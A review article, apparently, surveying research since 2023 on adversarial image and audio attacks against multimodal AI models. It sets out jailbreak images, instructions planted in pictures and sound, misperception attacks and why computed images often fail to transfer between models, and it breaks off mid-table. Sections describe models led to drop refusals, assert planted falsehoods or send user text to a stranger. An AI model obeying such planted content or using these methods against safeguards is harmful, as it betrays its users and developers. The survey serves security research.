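# Adversarial image, video and audio attacks on deployed multimodal AI models: what the evidence since 2023 shows

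## What an attack on a multimodal chat system is, and what counts as reproduction

Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answer questions about photographs and screenshots as well as text, and some also take sound and video. Each contains a multimodal model, which is a language model that takes other kinds of input besides text. Researchers call a model that takes images a vision-language model. An adversarial attack on such a system is an input prepared to make the system misread it, break its developer's rules or follow a stranger's instructions. It can be as crude as a sentence printed on a picture, or it can be a pattern of small pixel changes, calculated by a program, that most people would overlook.

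Researchers have reported many such attacks since 2023. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works, of which 58 involve images or video and 9 involve sound. This count combines experiments that differ greatly in the strength of their evidence. The attacker had a full copy of the model in some experiments, but could only post a picture and wait in others. Some results come from a single group, while others have also been obtained elsewhere by other groups.

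### From file to answer

A picture passes through several stages before the language model can use it, and an attack has to survive all of them.

The service first resizes the picture, under rules that differ by company and model. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a picture of 2048 by 2048 pixels shrinks to 1600 by 1600 for GPT-6 Astra at the "high" detail setting, and to 768 by 768 for the older GPT-4o. Under the limits in Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels reaches Claude 4.7 and later models at full size but shrinks to 1456 by 819 for earlier ones. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so it can smear a fine pattern computed for a different size, while large printed words stay legible.

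The encoder then turns the picture into numbers. It divides the image into small squares and produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for each. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their encoders, but open-weight models, whose learned parameters (weights) anyone can download, show how the encoder is usually built. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder made by further training SigLIP-2, whose weights were already public. The older LLaVA-1.5, one of three models compared in *Counting Circuits* (2026), connects a CLIP encoder to a language model. CLIP is a family of encoders that learned to match images with captions, and because they are public, attackers can study them too.

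A small connector then converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model expects. In Qwen3-VL, it is a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one token, the unit in which a language model handles text. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the converted vectors in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL enter the language model's context like those of any other token. The picture and the question then form one sequence. This arrangement does not guarantee that the model will treat words in the picture as material to read and the user's words as a request to carry out.

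In symbols adapted from Jain and colleagues, the answer to a picture $X$ and a question $T$ is

$$Y = g\big(f(E(X),\, T)\big)$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $f$ the step that combines picture and text, and $g$ the language model. If an attacker can make $E(X)$ resemble the encoding of some other picture, $f$ and $g$ can work perfectly and the answer will still be wrong.

According to Google's documentation, Gemini also represents audio as tokens, using 32 for each second. It reduces the recording to 16 kilobits per second and merges its channels into one. It processes birdsong and sirens as well as speech, so an audio attack does not have to contain words.

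The product a customer uses combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), filters for inputs and outputs, and tools such as web search, a browser or an image generator. These additions can decide the outcome of a test. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered a screenshot of a news article so that models would mistake its subject for Elon Musk. Grok 4.2 named Musk in all five tries. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 named nobody, because both decline to identify people in pictures. That rule stopped the attack, so the experiment does not show whether the altered image misled their encoders.

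### Three goals

In a misperception attack, the model reports something other than what a person sees or hears. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of a 50-dollar watch so that its encoding resembled that of a Rolex, and ChatGPT then recommended it over a 440-dollar Casio. The recommendation was helpful and honest given how the model perceived the watch, and training the model to refuse bad requests would not have helped because the request was harmless. Researchers distinguish untargeted attacks, which only need the description to be wrong, from targeted attacks, which are harder because the description must match something the attacker chose. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the identities of ten celebrities, Grok 4.2 failed to recognise the true person in 95.6% of the altered pictures but named the intended one in only 54.4%.

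A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model trained not to write insulting verses about a named colleague might write them when a user attaches a specially computed picture to the request. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak, and the model may have interpreted the picture correctly.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a concert poster might include small print asking any AI reader to reply in rhyme. Someone photographs the poster, asks an assistant for the date, and gets a couplet. The victim is the user, who didn't ask for a rhyme. The rhyme is harmless, but a planted instruction could do harm if the assistant can send mail or spend money.

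The goals can overlap in their effects. Zhang and colleagues altered pictures of public figures so that an image generator took them for unknown people, and the generator then made pictures of the celebrities that it had otherwise refused to make. The outcome resembles a jailbreak, but the mechanism was misperception, and a defence would have to address the mechanism. Jain and colleagues likewise sort works by primary aim: 20 concern the correctness of answers, 21 safety rules and 14 control of the model's behaviour. Another 11 concern tampering with training, for instance by planting doctored pictures and captions in the data from which a developer trains a model or later adapts it. (One work falls under two headings.)

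### What the attacker needs

From most to least demanding, the levels of access are these:

1. The target's own weights. The attacker can calculate, for every pixel, which direction of change brings the desired answer closer, and repeat the step until the model gives way. This is a white-box attack. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, computed images in this way against open-weight models, and every image jailbroke the model it was computed on, in fewer than 500 steps.

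2. The weights of one component, or of a close relative. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), the attacker has full access to the encoder alone. The researchers call this realistic because many competitive models, Qwen-VL and Phi-Vision among them, are public. That argument covers products built on such models; it does not cover GPT or Claude. As for relatives, Schaeffer and colleagues got strong results against most of their targets by computing an image on eight models that differed from the target only in some detail of training. They concede that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar".

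3. Public surrogate models only. The attacker computes the attack on open models and relies on transfer, meaning its success on a model other than the one it was computed on. Zhang and colleagues worked this way, with several public CLIP encoders and no knowledge of the commercial models' weights or design.

4. Repeated queries to the target. The attacker has nothing to compute on, sends many variants and keeps what works. The price is time, fees and the risk that the developer notices.

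5. Ordinary content that a product will read. The attacker posts a picture, lists an item for sale or uploads a recording, and waits for somebody's assistant to process it.

A black-box attack is one made without access to the target model's weights. Jain and colleagues class 36 of their 65 works as black-box, 16 as white-box, 4 as "gray-box" (partial knowledge) and 9 as mixed. A black-box attack does not necessarily have a commercial target, since a researcher can treat an open model as if its weights were hidden.

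An attack may also need one kind of access to build and another to deliver. A dishonest seller could use public encoders to compute an adversarial product photograph, then test it through a paid programming interface (API) before posting it on a shopping site. Zhang and colleagues assume attackers can test privately in this way, so they regard their success rates as lower bounds.

An attack's result can depend on whether the attacker also controls the user's question. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reader sees a headline announcing the death of an unnamed billionaire, but the model receives a photograph of Musk instead. Asked who had died, Grok rejected the story because nothing else corroborated it. Asked only "who is it?", it answered "Elon Musk", which a reader who had seen the headline would take as confirmation that Musk had died. An attacker on social media can post both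 the picture and the question, but in a private chat the attack has to work with whatever the victim asks.

### The perturbation budget

A perturbation is a small change to an image or sound, computed to alter the model's output. Researchers usually limit it with a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, the most that any one pixel value may change. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255. At a budget of 8/255, no value changes by more than 8, or about 3% of the scale.

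That sounds like very little room. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. Each can stay where it is or move to one of 16 neighbouring whole numbers (fewer near the ends of the scale), which permits something like $10^{185{,}000}$ different pictures. An encoder computes weighted sums of pixel values, so thousands of changes too small to notice can all push a sum in the same direction. The attack of Zhang and colleagues searches this space for the picture $x$ that solves

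$$\max_{x} \sum_{f} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x), f(x_{\text{target}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{\text{source}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The sum runs over the public encoders $f$, and "sim" measures how closely two encodings point in the same direction. The condition on the right is the budget, which means no single change may exceed $\varepsilon$.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes can be visible in a high-resolution picture even at a budget of 4/255 or 8/255. For medicine boxes, where the models could read the printed name, they had to raise the budget to 32/255, about 12.5% of the scale. Success rates at different budgets therefore do not describe equally stealthy attacks. The budget is also irrelevant to pictures with readable text added, because a white letter on a black background visibly changes its pixels by the full scale.

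### Attack success rate

Most papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful under the study's own rule. This rate depends as much on the rule as on the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight text jailbreaks on three small open-weight models under several rules. One attack translated forbidden requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and in 2.7% when another model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Part of the gap arose because many answers merely translated the request back into English, as 31 of 50 did on one of the models.

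The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, even though the attack itself has not improved. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the same 50 forbidden requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. When they counted a request as a success if the selected best answer passed, the success rate was 100% under the refusal-phrase rule and 50% under the stricter judge.

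The same issue arises with images. Zhang and colleagues asked six models whether eight altered photographs of historical events were genuine, repeating each test five times and averaging the results. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly called the photographs fake in 37.5% of runs. But every model erred at least once in five tries on seven of the eight photographs, so if the researchers had counted a single error as a successful attack on that photograph, Claude's figure would have been at least 87.5%.

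A success rate also needs a baseline, since models sometimes give unsafe answers without any attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems with the same harmful requests, first plain and then disguised, in text only. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the rate without an attack was already more than half the rate under attack. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests, possibly because they recognised the disguise or failed to understand the request.

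### Grades of support

Four grades describe how far a published attack has been checked:

| Grade | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Authors only | The group that published the attack is the only one to report results with it |
| Rerun | Another group has tested the published attack, possibly as a baseline in its own paper |
| Conceptual replication | An independent group has obtained the same effect with its own method or implementation |
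| Live product | Somebody has shown the attack on a product that the public could use, with the company's own prompt, filters and tools in place |

Reruns vary in quality. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reran 30 published jailbreaks, 22 with the official code and 8 from the paper's text alone, and matched the original data, target model, settings and, where feasible, the judge. A baseline in another paper is usually weaker evidence. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, adapted eight attacks to the models and computers they had, and say they did not aim to reproduce the original scores. Researchers who propose a new attack also have little reason to tune an old one for its best performance, so a low score in such a comparison casts doubt on the old attack but does not refute it.

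Conceptual replication can be stronger evidence than an exact rerun because it shows that the effect does not depend on one group's code or choice of pictures. For example, after other groups had reported that perturbations computed on CLIP encoders transfer to commercial models, Zhang and colleagues obtained the effect again with a deliberately basic method on models from 2026.

A live demonstration shows that an attack got past all the safeguards the company had placed around the model on the day of the test, but the result may come from a single group that tried only a few images. A test through an API uses the real commercial model, but may leave out the product's own prompt, filters and tools. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between the two kinds of test, reporting on Grok 4.2 separately from the Grok assistant that answers users on the social network X.

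Anyone can download an open-weight model years later and feed it the same picture, but outsiders cannot repeat an attack on a closed model, whose weights the company keeps, once the company has replaced or withdrawn the model. OpenAI already lists GPT-5, o1, o3 and o4-mini for shutdown. A successor may have a different encoder, resizing rules and safety training, and the company can change a product's filters without renaming it.

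Even modest further training can make a computed image much less effective. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one on a model that had gone through its training data once, and a second model rated the harmfulness of the answers at about 87.5%. When they tried the same image on the model after three passes through the same data, the rating fell to about 40%, compared with about 30% without any attack. A success on a newer version therefore strengthens the original claim, but a failure could mean that the company fixed the weakness, that the update broke that particular image by accident, or that the first result was wrong.

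## Experiments with full access to open-weight models

In mid-2023, when researchers first attacked multimodal chat models with computed images, GPT-4 accepted images from only some users and Google had not yet released Gemini. The researchers instead worked on open-weight models, which gave them white-box access.

### Why a picture is easier to optimise than a sentence

Changing a pixel's value from 120 to 121 shifts the model's output slightly. The gradient, a list of the slopes of the output with respect to every pixel, shows which way to change each one, and a program can follow it in small steps. Words can't be changed gradually, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "tax". The gradient therefore gives only a rough guess at the effect of swapping one word for another, and the program has to try out replacements.

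In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared text and image attacks on MiniGPT-4, which connects an image encoder to the open language model Vicuna. They gave both attacks the same objective and the same 32 tokens of space in the model's input. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 32 tokens allow $10^{128}$ combinations, while a picture of 224 by 224 pixels allows about $10^{362{,}507}$. The text attack took roughly 12 times as much computation, yet came less close to the objective than an image attack that could change each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its full range. The researchers add that no theorem guarantees this advantage and that better search methods for text could narrow it.

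Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that two existing text attacks could make Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. To learn whether the model was robust or the attacks were poor, they tested the attacks on the older GPT-2, using problems they had already solved by brute force. The better attack solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when allowed ten times as many tokens. Its failure to find a harmful input was therefore no evidence that none existed.

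An image attack with full access usually solves some version of this problem:

$$\min_{x} \sum_{i} -\log p\big(y_i \mid x, t_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $t_i$ is one of the questions a user might ask, and $y_i$ is the answer the attacker wants the model to give. The quantity $-\log p$ falls as that answer becomes more probable. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly shifts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the sum, then pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than the budget $\varepsilon$. Including many questions in the sum helps the altered picture work with questions the attacker never tried.

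The attacker often needs to specify only how the answer starts. Carlini and colleagues found that once a model begins with harmful text, it tends to continue that way.

### The attacks of 2023

Carlini and colleagues' attacks on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 succeeded in 100% of attempts. Each attack started from random noise and ran for at most 500 steps. There was no tight limit on the changes to the image, but the changes needed were small. An attempt counted as a success if the chosen toxic word appeared anywhere in the output, which is a lenient rule because the output could include the word and then reject it. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the average distortions it reports differ by a factor of about three to five.

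Qi and colleagues wanted one picture that would weaken a model's refusals in general. They collected 66 derogatory sentences and computed a picture that made MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce them, with no question attached. They then paired the picture with 40 harmful requests, drew ten answers to each and judged the answers by hand. This was the share of answers, in per cent, that gave the harmful content:

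| Input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Altered, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Altered, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Altered, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Altered, no budget | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Text attack | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

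The 66 sentences contained no instructions for crimes, so the picture had done more than make the model repeat them. But MiniGPT-4 was easy to attack, since it already complied with half the requests about violence and crime when given an ordinary photograph of a panda. A version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had much stronger safety training, provides better evidence. On 1,225 prompts chosen to invite toxic continuations, an altered picture raised the share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%.

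In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) also attacked LLaVA with Llama 2 Chat, and used the method for more than jailbreaks. They tried to make the model output a fixed sentence, send the user's text to a stranger, drop its refusals, or assert something false. Each kind of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. The fixed-sentence attack counted as a success only if the whole output matched the target exactly, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 instructions that they had not used to compute the image. Their best images reached 100%, but they found none that worked under the tightest limit on changes to the image. Computing one image could take up to 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor. They also tried confining the changes to a square patch. An attacker who controlled only one image on a web page would face this limit when targeting an agent that reads screenshots.

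The false-belief attack, which aims to make the model talk as if, for example, the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, needed a different construction. Writing thousands of suitable answers would be tedious, and most questions have nothing to do with the tower. Bailey and colleagues instead ran LLaVA with a written instruction to believe the claim and recorded the probability it gave to every possible next token. They then computed an image that produced the same probabilities without the instruction. These probabilities carry more information than the answer, because an instruction can shift them slightly without changing the answer's wording.

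Two months earlier, *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) had used one method to plant instructions in both images and sound recordings. Two other approaches failed. LLaVA and PandaGPT, the two open models used, did not follow instructions written visibly on an image. The researchers also could not find an image whose encoding matched that of a written instruction, because the image and text encoders produce vectors that are too far apart. Bailey and colleagues ran into the same obstacle in informal tests.

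The successful method made the model write the instruction itself. The picture forced a first reply saying that the model would, for example, talk like a pirate. Because a chatbot keeps its own replies in the conversation, the model processed that statement again at each later turn and followed it. It could still describe the picture correctly. The researchers concede that the attack is less than stealthy, since the user would see the statement. They set no limit on the size of the changes and reported example dialogues without success rates, describing them as initial proofs of concept.

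By the grades set out earlier, white-box control of open models has strong conceptual replication, although the experiments vary in rigour. The teams of Carlini, Qi and Bagdasaryan published within about a month of one another, with different code and different goals, and all three found that a computed image could control what an open model wrote. Schaeffer and colleagues later studied more than 40 open models and jailbroke every one they attacked directly.

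### One picture for many questions: CroPA and its rerun

An attacker who posts a picture cannot know what people will ask about it. The Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), which Luo and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this by setting two perturbations against each other:

$$\min_{\delta_v} \max_{\delta_t} L\big(f(x_v + \delta_v,\ x_t + \delta_t),\ T\big)$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model $f$ gives the target text $T$. The attacker alters the picture $x_v$ with one perturbation, $\delta_v$, to lower the loss, and alters the encoded question $x_t$ with another, $\delta_t$, to raise it. The picture is therefore optimized to produce $T$ even when the encoded question is altered to make $T$ as unlikely as possible. The attacker then discards $\delta_t$ and keeps the altered picture.

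In *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), Mittal, Pandey and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology in Roorkee reran the attack with the original code. They tested four claims: that CroPA works across questions for various target texts, that it beats simpler attacks however many questions are used to compute it, that its success rises with more steps, and that it keeps its lead when the user supplies extra example pictures. They checked these claims on OpenFlamingo and used BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA mainly to test extensions of the attack.

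The reproduction study reports that it reproduced all four claims. Averaged across tasks, CroPA made OpenFlamingo give the exact target text in 50.3% to 86.8% of tests, depending on which of six targets was used. This was 7 to 16 percentage points above the strongest simpler attack. Success varied widely by task. It was above 86% for every target text when the user asked a question about the picture, but ranged from 0.1% to 68.9% when the user asked for a caption.

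The third and fourth claims also held overall, with similar exceptions. The success rate rose on average with more steps but was unstable within individual tasks. With two example pictures added, CroPA still led overall, at 66.4% against 57.3%, but its success rate on captions fell from 42.0% to 3.0%. For two target texts, the paper's BLIP-2 results match its OpenFlamingo results to the fourth decimal place. This looks like a copying error, so the paper's BLIP-2 comparisons need some caution.

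Attacking 50 pictures took more than six hours on a processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, or about seven minutes each. That is practical for someone with one picture to post, but it kept the team from computing pictures that target several models at once.

The pictures moved poorly to other models. This is how often, in per cent, a picture computed on one model led another to give a wrong output of any kind:

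| Computed on | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA | OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | – | 50.7 | 30.4 | 14.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 22.9 | – | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| OpenFlamingo | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 | – |

The highest figure came from a pair of models with similar encoders. It rose to 68.5% when Mittal and colleagues changed the attack to also target the encoder's internal vectors, but images computed on OpenFlamingo still misled the other models only about one time in ten.

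### Attacks on the encoder alone

If the encoder matters this much, an attacker might not need the language model at all. *VEAttack*, by Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses the weights of the encoder and nothing else. In the notation introduced earlier, it looks for the picture that solves

$$\min_{x}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(E(x),\, E(x_0)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

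so that the encoding of the altered picture points as far as possible from that of the original. The attack of Zhang and colleagues pulls an encoding towards a picture of the attacker's choice. VEAttack only pushes it away, and so it is untargeted.

An attack's effect depends on which of CLIP's vectors it targets. CLIP produces one vector that summarises the whole picture and a list of vectors for its parts, and multimodal models typically use the list. Without an attack, LLaVA-1.5's captions scored 115.5 on a measure of agreement with human-written captions. An attack on the summary vector at 4/255 lowered the score to 25.5, and an attack on the list lowered it to 7.1.

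On average across two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, the attack cut the caption score by 94.5%. It cut accuracy on questions about text in pictures by 75.7%, from an already low 33.3% to 8.1%. Accuracy on general questions about pictures fell less, from 66.2% to 36.3%. Mei and colleagues found that the models rely more on the wording of the user's request when answering questions than when writing captions. Some answers are also easy to guess without seeing the picture.

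Attacks that use access to the whole model are still stronger. An older white-box method reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on text in pictures to zero, while VEAttack reduced it to 10.1%. But the older method would have needed an estimated 41.9 hours to process the captioning data, compared with 8.5 for VEAttack.

The attack also depends on which encoder the pictures are computed on. Pictures computed on OpenAI's original CLIP, with a larger budget of 16/255, barely affected Qwen-VL, which uses a different and bigger CLIP encoder. Its caption score fell from 138.5 to 131.2. Retraining the same encoder can also be enough to stop the attack. When Mei and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a version of CLIP that other researchers had hardened by training it on adversarial pictures, pictures computed on the original version lowered its score only from 102.4 to 100.4. Pictures computed on the hardened encoder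 cut the score by about half and did more damage to other models than pictures computed on ordinary CLIP. An attacker may therefore do better by starting from a hardened public encoder than from a standard one.

### When an attacker would have the weights

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call white-box access realistic because developers release strong models openly and a security breach may expose the code of closed ones. The second reason is speculative as a basis for judging current products, since attackers would need the weights as well as the code to calculate gradients, and no team tested a leaked commercial model.

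The first reason is sound for a service that runs a public model. Anyone can download Qwen3-VL, use it to compute an adversarial image, and post the image where customers of a company hosting the same model will come across it. Planted instructions are the main worry here. Jailbreaks are less of a concern because anyone with the weights can run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing. A jailbreak image helps an attacker only if they want to use the hosted copy, perhaps because it is connected to tools or data they lack.

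Even then the attacker's copy may differ from the product. Further training by the company can weaken a computed picture, as Schaeffer and colleagues found, and resizing or compression may damage it before it reaches the encoder. Qi and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to the picture and then cleans it up with an image generator. For a picture altered within 16/255, this reduced MiniGPT-4's toxic outputs from 53.6% to 37.5% at the best of three noise levels, close to the 34.8% it produced without an attack. They had not designed the attack to survive this defence, and they warn that one designed to do so might succeed.

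None of these teams attacked a service open to the public. The personal assistant that Bailey and colleagues describe, which could access email and act for its user, was hypothetical. The two papers from 2025 mostly tested models from 2023, so their success rates cannot be assumed to hold for Qwen3-VL or other recent open models. Attackers can still try the same method on newer models, because anyone with the weights can calculate gradients from the answer back to the pixels. Only new tests can show how large a perturbation a newer model would require and how reliably the attack would work.

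For GPT and Claude, the white-box results have no direct application, and an attack with computed pictures depends on transfer.

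## Images optimised to change a model's behaviour: tests of transfer

In 2024 researchers had good reasons to expect that jailbreak pictures computed on open models would transfer to other models. GCG, a text attack from 2023, uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that stops a model from refusing. Strings computed on open language models had also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Adversarial pictures made for one image classifier had long worked on others, and a picture gives an attacker far more to adjust than a short string does.

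### More than 40 open models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this expectation in a study published at ICLR 2025, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. They used more than 40 open models, including 18 built for the study. Most of the models belonged to Prismatic, a suite that pairs various encoders with various language models. This let them check whether an image transfers more easily between models that share an encoder or a language model.

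The researchers did not limit how much the optimisation could change the images. Claude 3 Opus then rated the models' answers on how harmful they were and how much they would help a wrongdoer.

The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimised against but no other. Images failed to transfer even between models that shared an encoder or a language model, regardless of the language model's safety training, the starting image or the choice of harmful requests.

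They then optimised one image to jailbreak eight models at once, and repeated this for three different groups of eight. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests not used in the optimisation, but failed on every model outside the group. Running the optimisation for much longer did not improve transfer.

Surprisingly, jailbreaking eight models together took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that there may be so many possible pictures that the program can find one that works on those eight models without finding a weakness that models have in common. If so, adding models to the group would not help much, and an attacker would do better to limit which pictures the program can choose.

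The exceptions all involved near-identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models that started from the same encoder, language model and connector and were trained on overlapping data. An image optimised on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. Transfer to later versions of the same model, described earlier, was also partial.

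No image transferred to one near-identical model, even when the researchers optimised the image on eight of the models most similar to it. That model had the same starting components, but its developers had trained the connector alone before training the connector and language model together. For the other targets, transfer increased as the number of models used to optimise the image rose from one to two to eight, and with eight it came close to the maximum score. The way the connector feeds the image into the language model therefore seems to matter a great deal.

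Outsiders have no models closely related to GPT or Claude on which to optimise images, but they could make such models for a product built on a lightly adapted public model.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and they targeted only open models. But earlier studies had met the same difficulty. Bailey and colleagues had optimised images on two models at once, and the images still did not transfer. Qi and colleagues had found that their images increased toxic output from models they were not optimised on, but had not shown that the images fully jailbroke those models.

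### Models that turn pictures into tokens

The models in that study mostly join a ready-made encoder to a ready-made language model. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, which has a different design. Meta trained this open family of models on text and images together. Chameleon converts an image into 1,024 vectors and replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list, so the image becomes a sequence of tokens, much as text does.

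This step blocks the usual attack because a small change to a pixel normally leaves every token the same, so the gradient doesn't show how to change the image. Rando and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the replacement step smoothly and calculated gradients through it. One version of the network produced the vectors that the language model would receive, and the other produced probabilities for each possible token.

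They tested the attack on 80 harmful requests, using one model to judge whether the answers were unsafe and another to judge whether they were refusals. Without an attack, the smaller model, Chameleon-7B, gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of the requests. With an image computed separately for each request, the rate rose to 70.0% for the first version of the attack and 71.3% for the second. The researchers measured both rates with the imitation network in place of the real step. When they restored the real step, the rates were 0.0% and 47.5%. The 47.5% figure is the best guide to what an attacker could do to Chameleon-7B as people run it.

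The images did not transfer. On the larger Chameleon-30B, none produced an unsafe answer. On LLaVA-1.6, 10.0% of requests produced unsafe answers, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request out of 80. Images optimised to work on many requests did no better.

The first version's pictures had no effect even on Chameleon-7B once the real step was restored, so their failure to transfer is unsurprising. The second version's pictures are a fairer test, and they failed too. Chameleon-30B is a hard target, since it refused 98.8% of the plain requests and the Chameleon models often refuse harmless ones. The pictures' failure on LLaVA-1.6 is more informative, because GCG strings computed on Chameleon-7B did transfer to that model, raising its rate as high as 41.3%.

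Rando and colleagues, working independently of Schaeffer's group, used a different method and a different kind of model, and also found that ordinary jailbreak images failed to transfer. This is a conceptual replication, though the evidence for the second kind of model comes from a single model family.

### Why text might transfer where pictures do not

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why some attacks transfer between models and others don't. Models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but each represents those inputs internally in its own way. An attack that changes the shared input should therefore work on many models, while one that changes a model's internal representation should work only on models that represent things in the same way.

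Suppose network A records "cat" in its first internal number and "dog" in its second, while network B does the reverse. Their labels match on every photograph, but raising the first number makes A more likely to answer "cat" and B more likely to answer "dog".

The general argument begins with a network $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the internal representation of the input $x$ and $w$ holds the weights that turn it into an output. A second network represents the same input as $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and uses the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so the two networks always give the same output. Any change to $x$ therefore affects both equally. But a change $\delta$ to the representation shifts the two outputs by different amounts:

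$$\text{first network: } w \cdot \delta \qquad\qquad \text{second network: } w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second network is equally likely to be in the right or wrong direction. Its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions, the width of Chameleon-7B's language model, that is a little over 1%.

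Gupta and colleagues concede that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. In one, they computed GCG strings on pairs of models from a set of 16 Prismatic models and tested each string on the other 14. Success rates on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same string. They tended to be higher when the models shared a language model, while sharing an encoder made little difference.

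This test used no images, so it provides no direct evidence about image attacks. It does rule out one explanation for the earlier failures, that Prismatic models resist every kind of transfer attack.

Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors that different models' connectors produced for 100 ordinary images, and no two models produced similar vectors. They then bypassed the encoder and connector and directly optimised the vectors entering the language model. Those attacks did transfer, which suggests that the models diverge at the connector. This also fits the earlier case in which training the connector separately was enough to stop transfer. But an attacker who can only upload a picture cannot insert vectors after the connector.

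The account is weakest in how it classifies images. An image file is a shared input, because anyone can send the same file to every model. Gupta and colleagues instead treat it as a change to the model's representation, because the language model receives only vectors, and they compare its effect to that of a brain implant. By that reasoning, images that make a model misperceive what they show should not transfer either, but Zhang and colleagues' altered photographs did. A narrower version of the account is more plausible, in which an optimised image transfers when it exploits something the models have in common, which ordinary jailbreak images usually do not. Gupta and colleagues' paper shares two authors with Schaeffer's study, so it is not independent support for that study's findings. It also leaves out models like Chameleon.

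### UltraBreak and the case for transferable jailbreaks

If images optimised in the ordinary way fail to transfer because the optimisation program has too much freedom, restricting the program might produce images that do transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the UltraBreak attack, which computes a single image on one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B.

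Cui and colleagues made two main changes. First, they randomly shifted, rotated and resized the image during optimisation and penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so that fragile patterns gave no advantage. Second, they rewarded answers close in meaning to the target, whereas earlier attacks required the exact words. The resulting image contains shapes that resemble letters. They argue that these shapes transfer to other models because many vision-language models have learned to read text.

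UltraBreak also rewrites the user's request, using a fixed text template that asks for a list of steps and dictates how the answer should begin. Some of its success might therefore come from the text. Cui and colleagues tested this by sending the template without the picture. Another language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request. These are the success rates, in per cent, on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

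| Model | Plain request | Template only | Template and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (attacked) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
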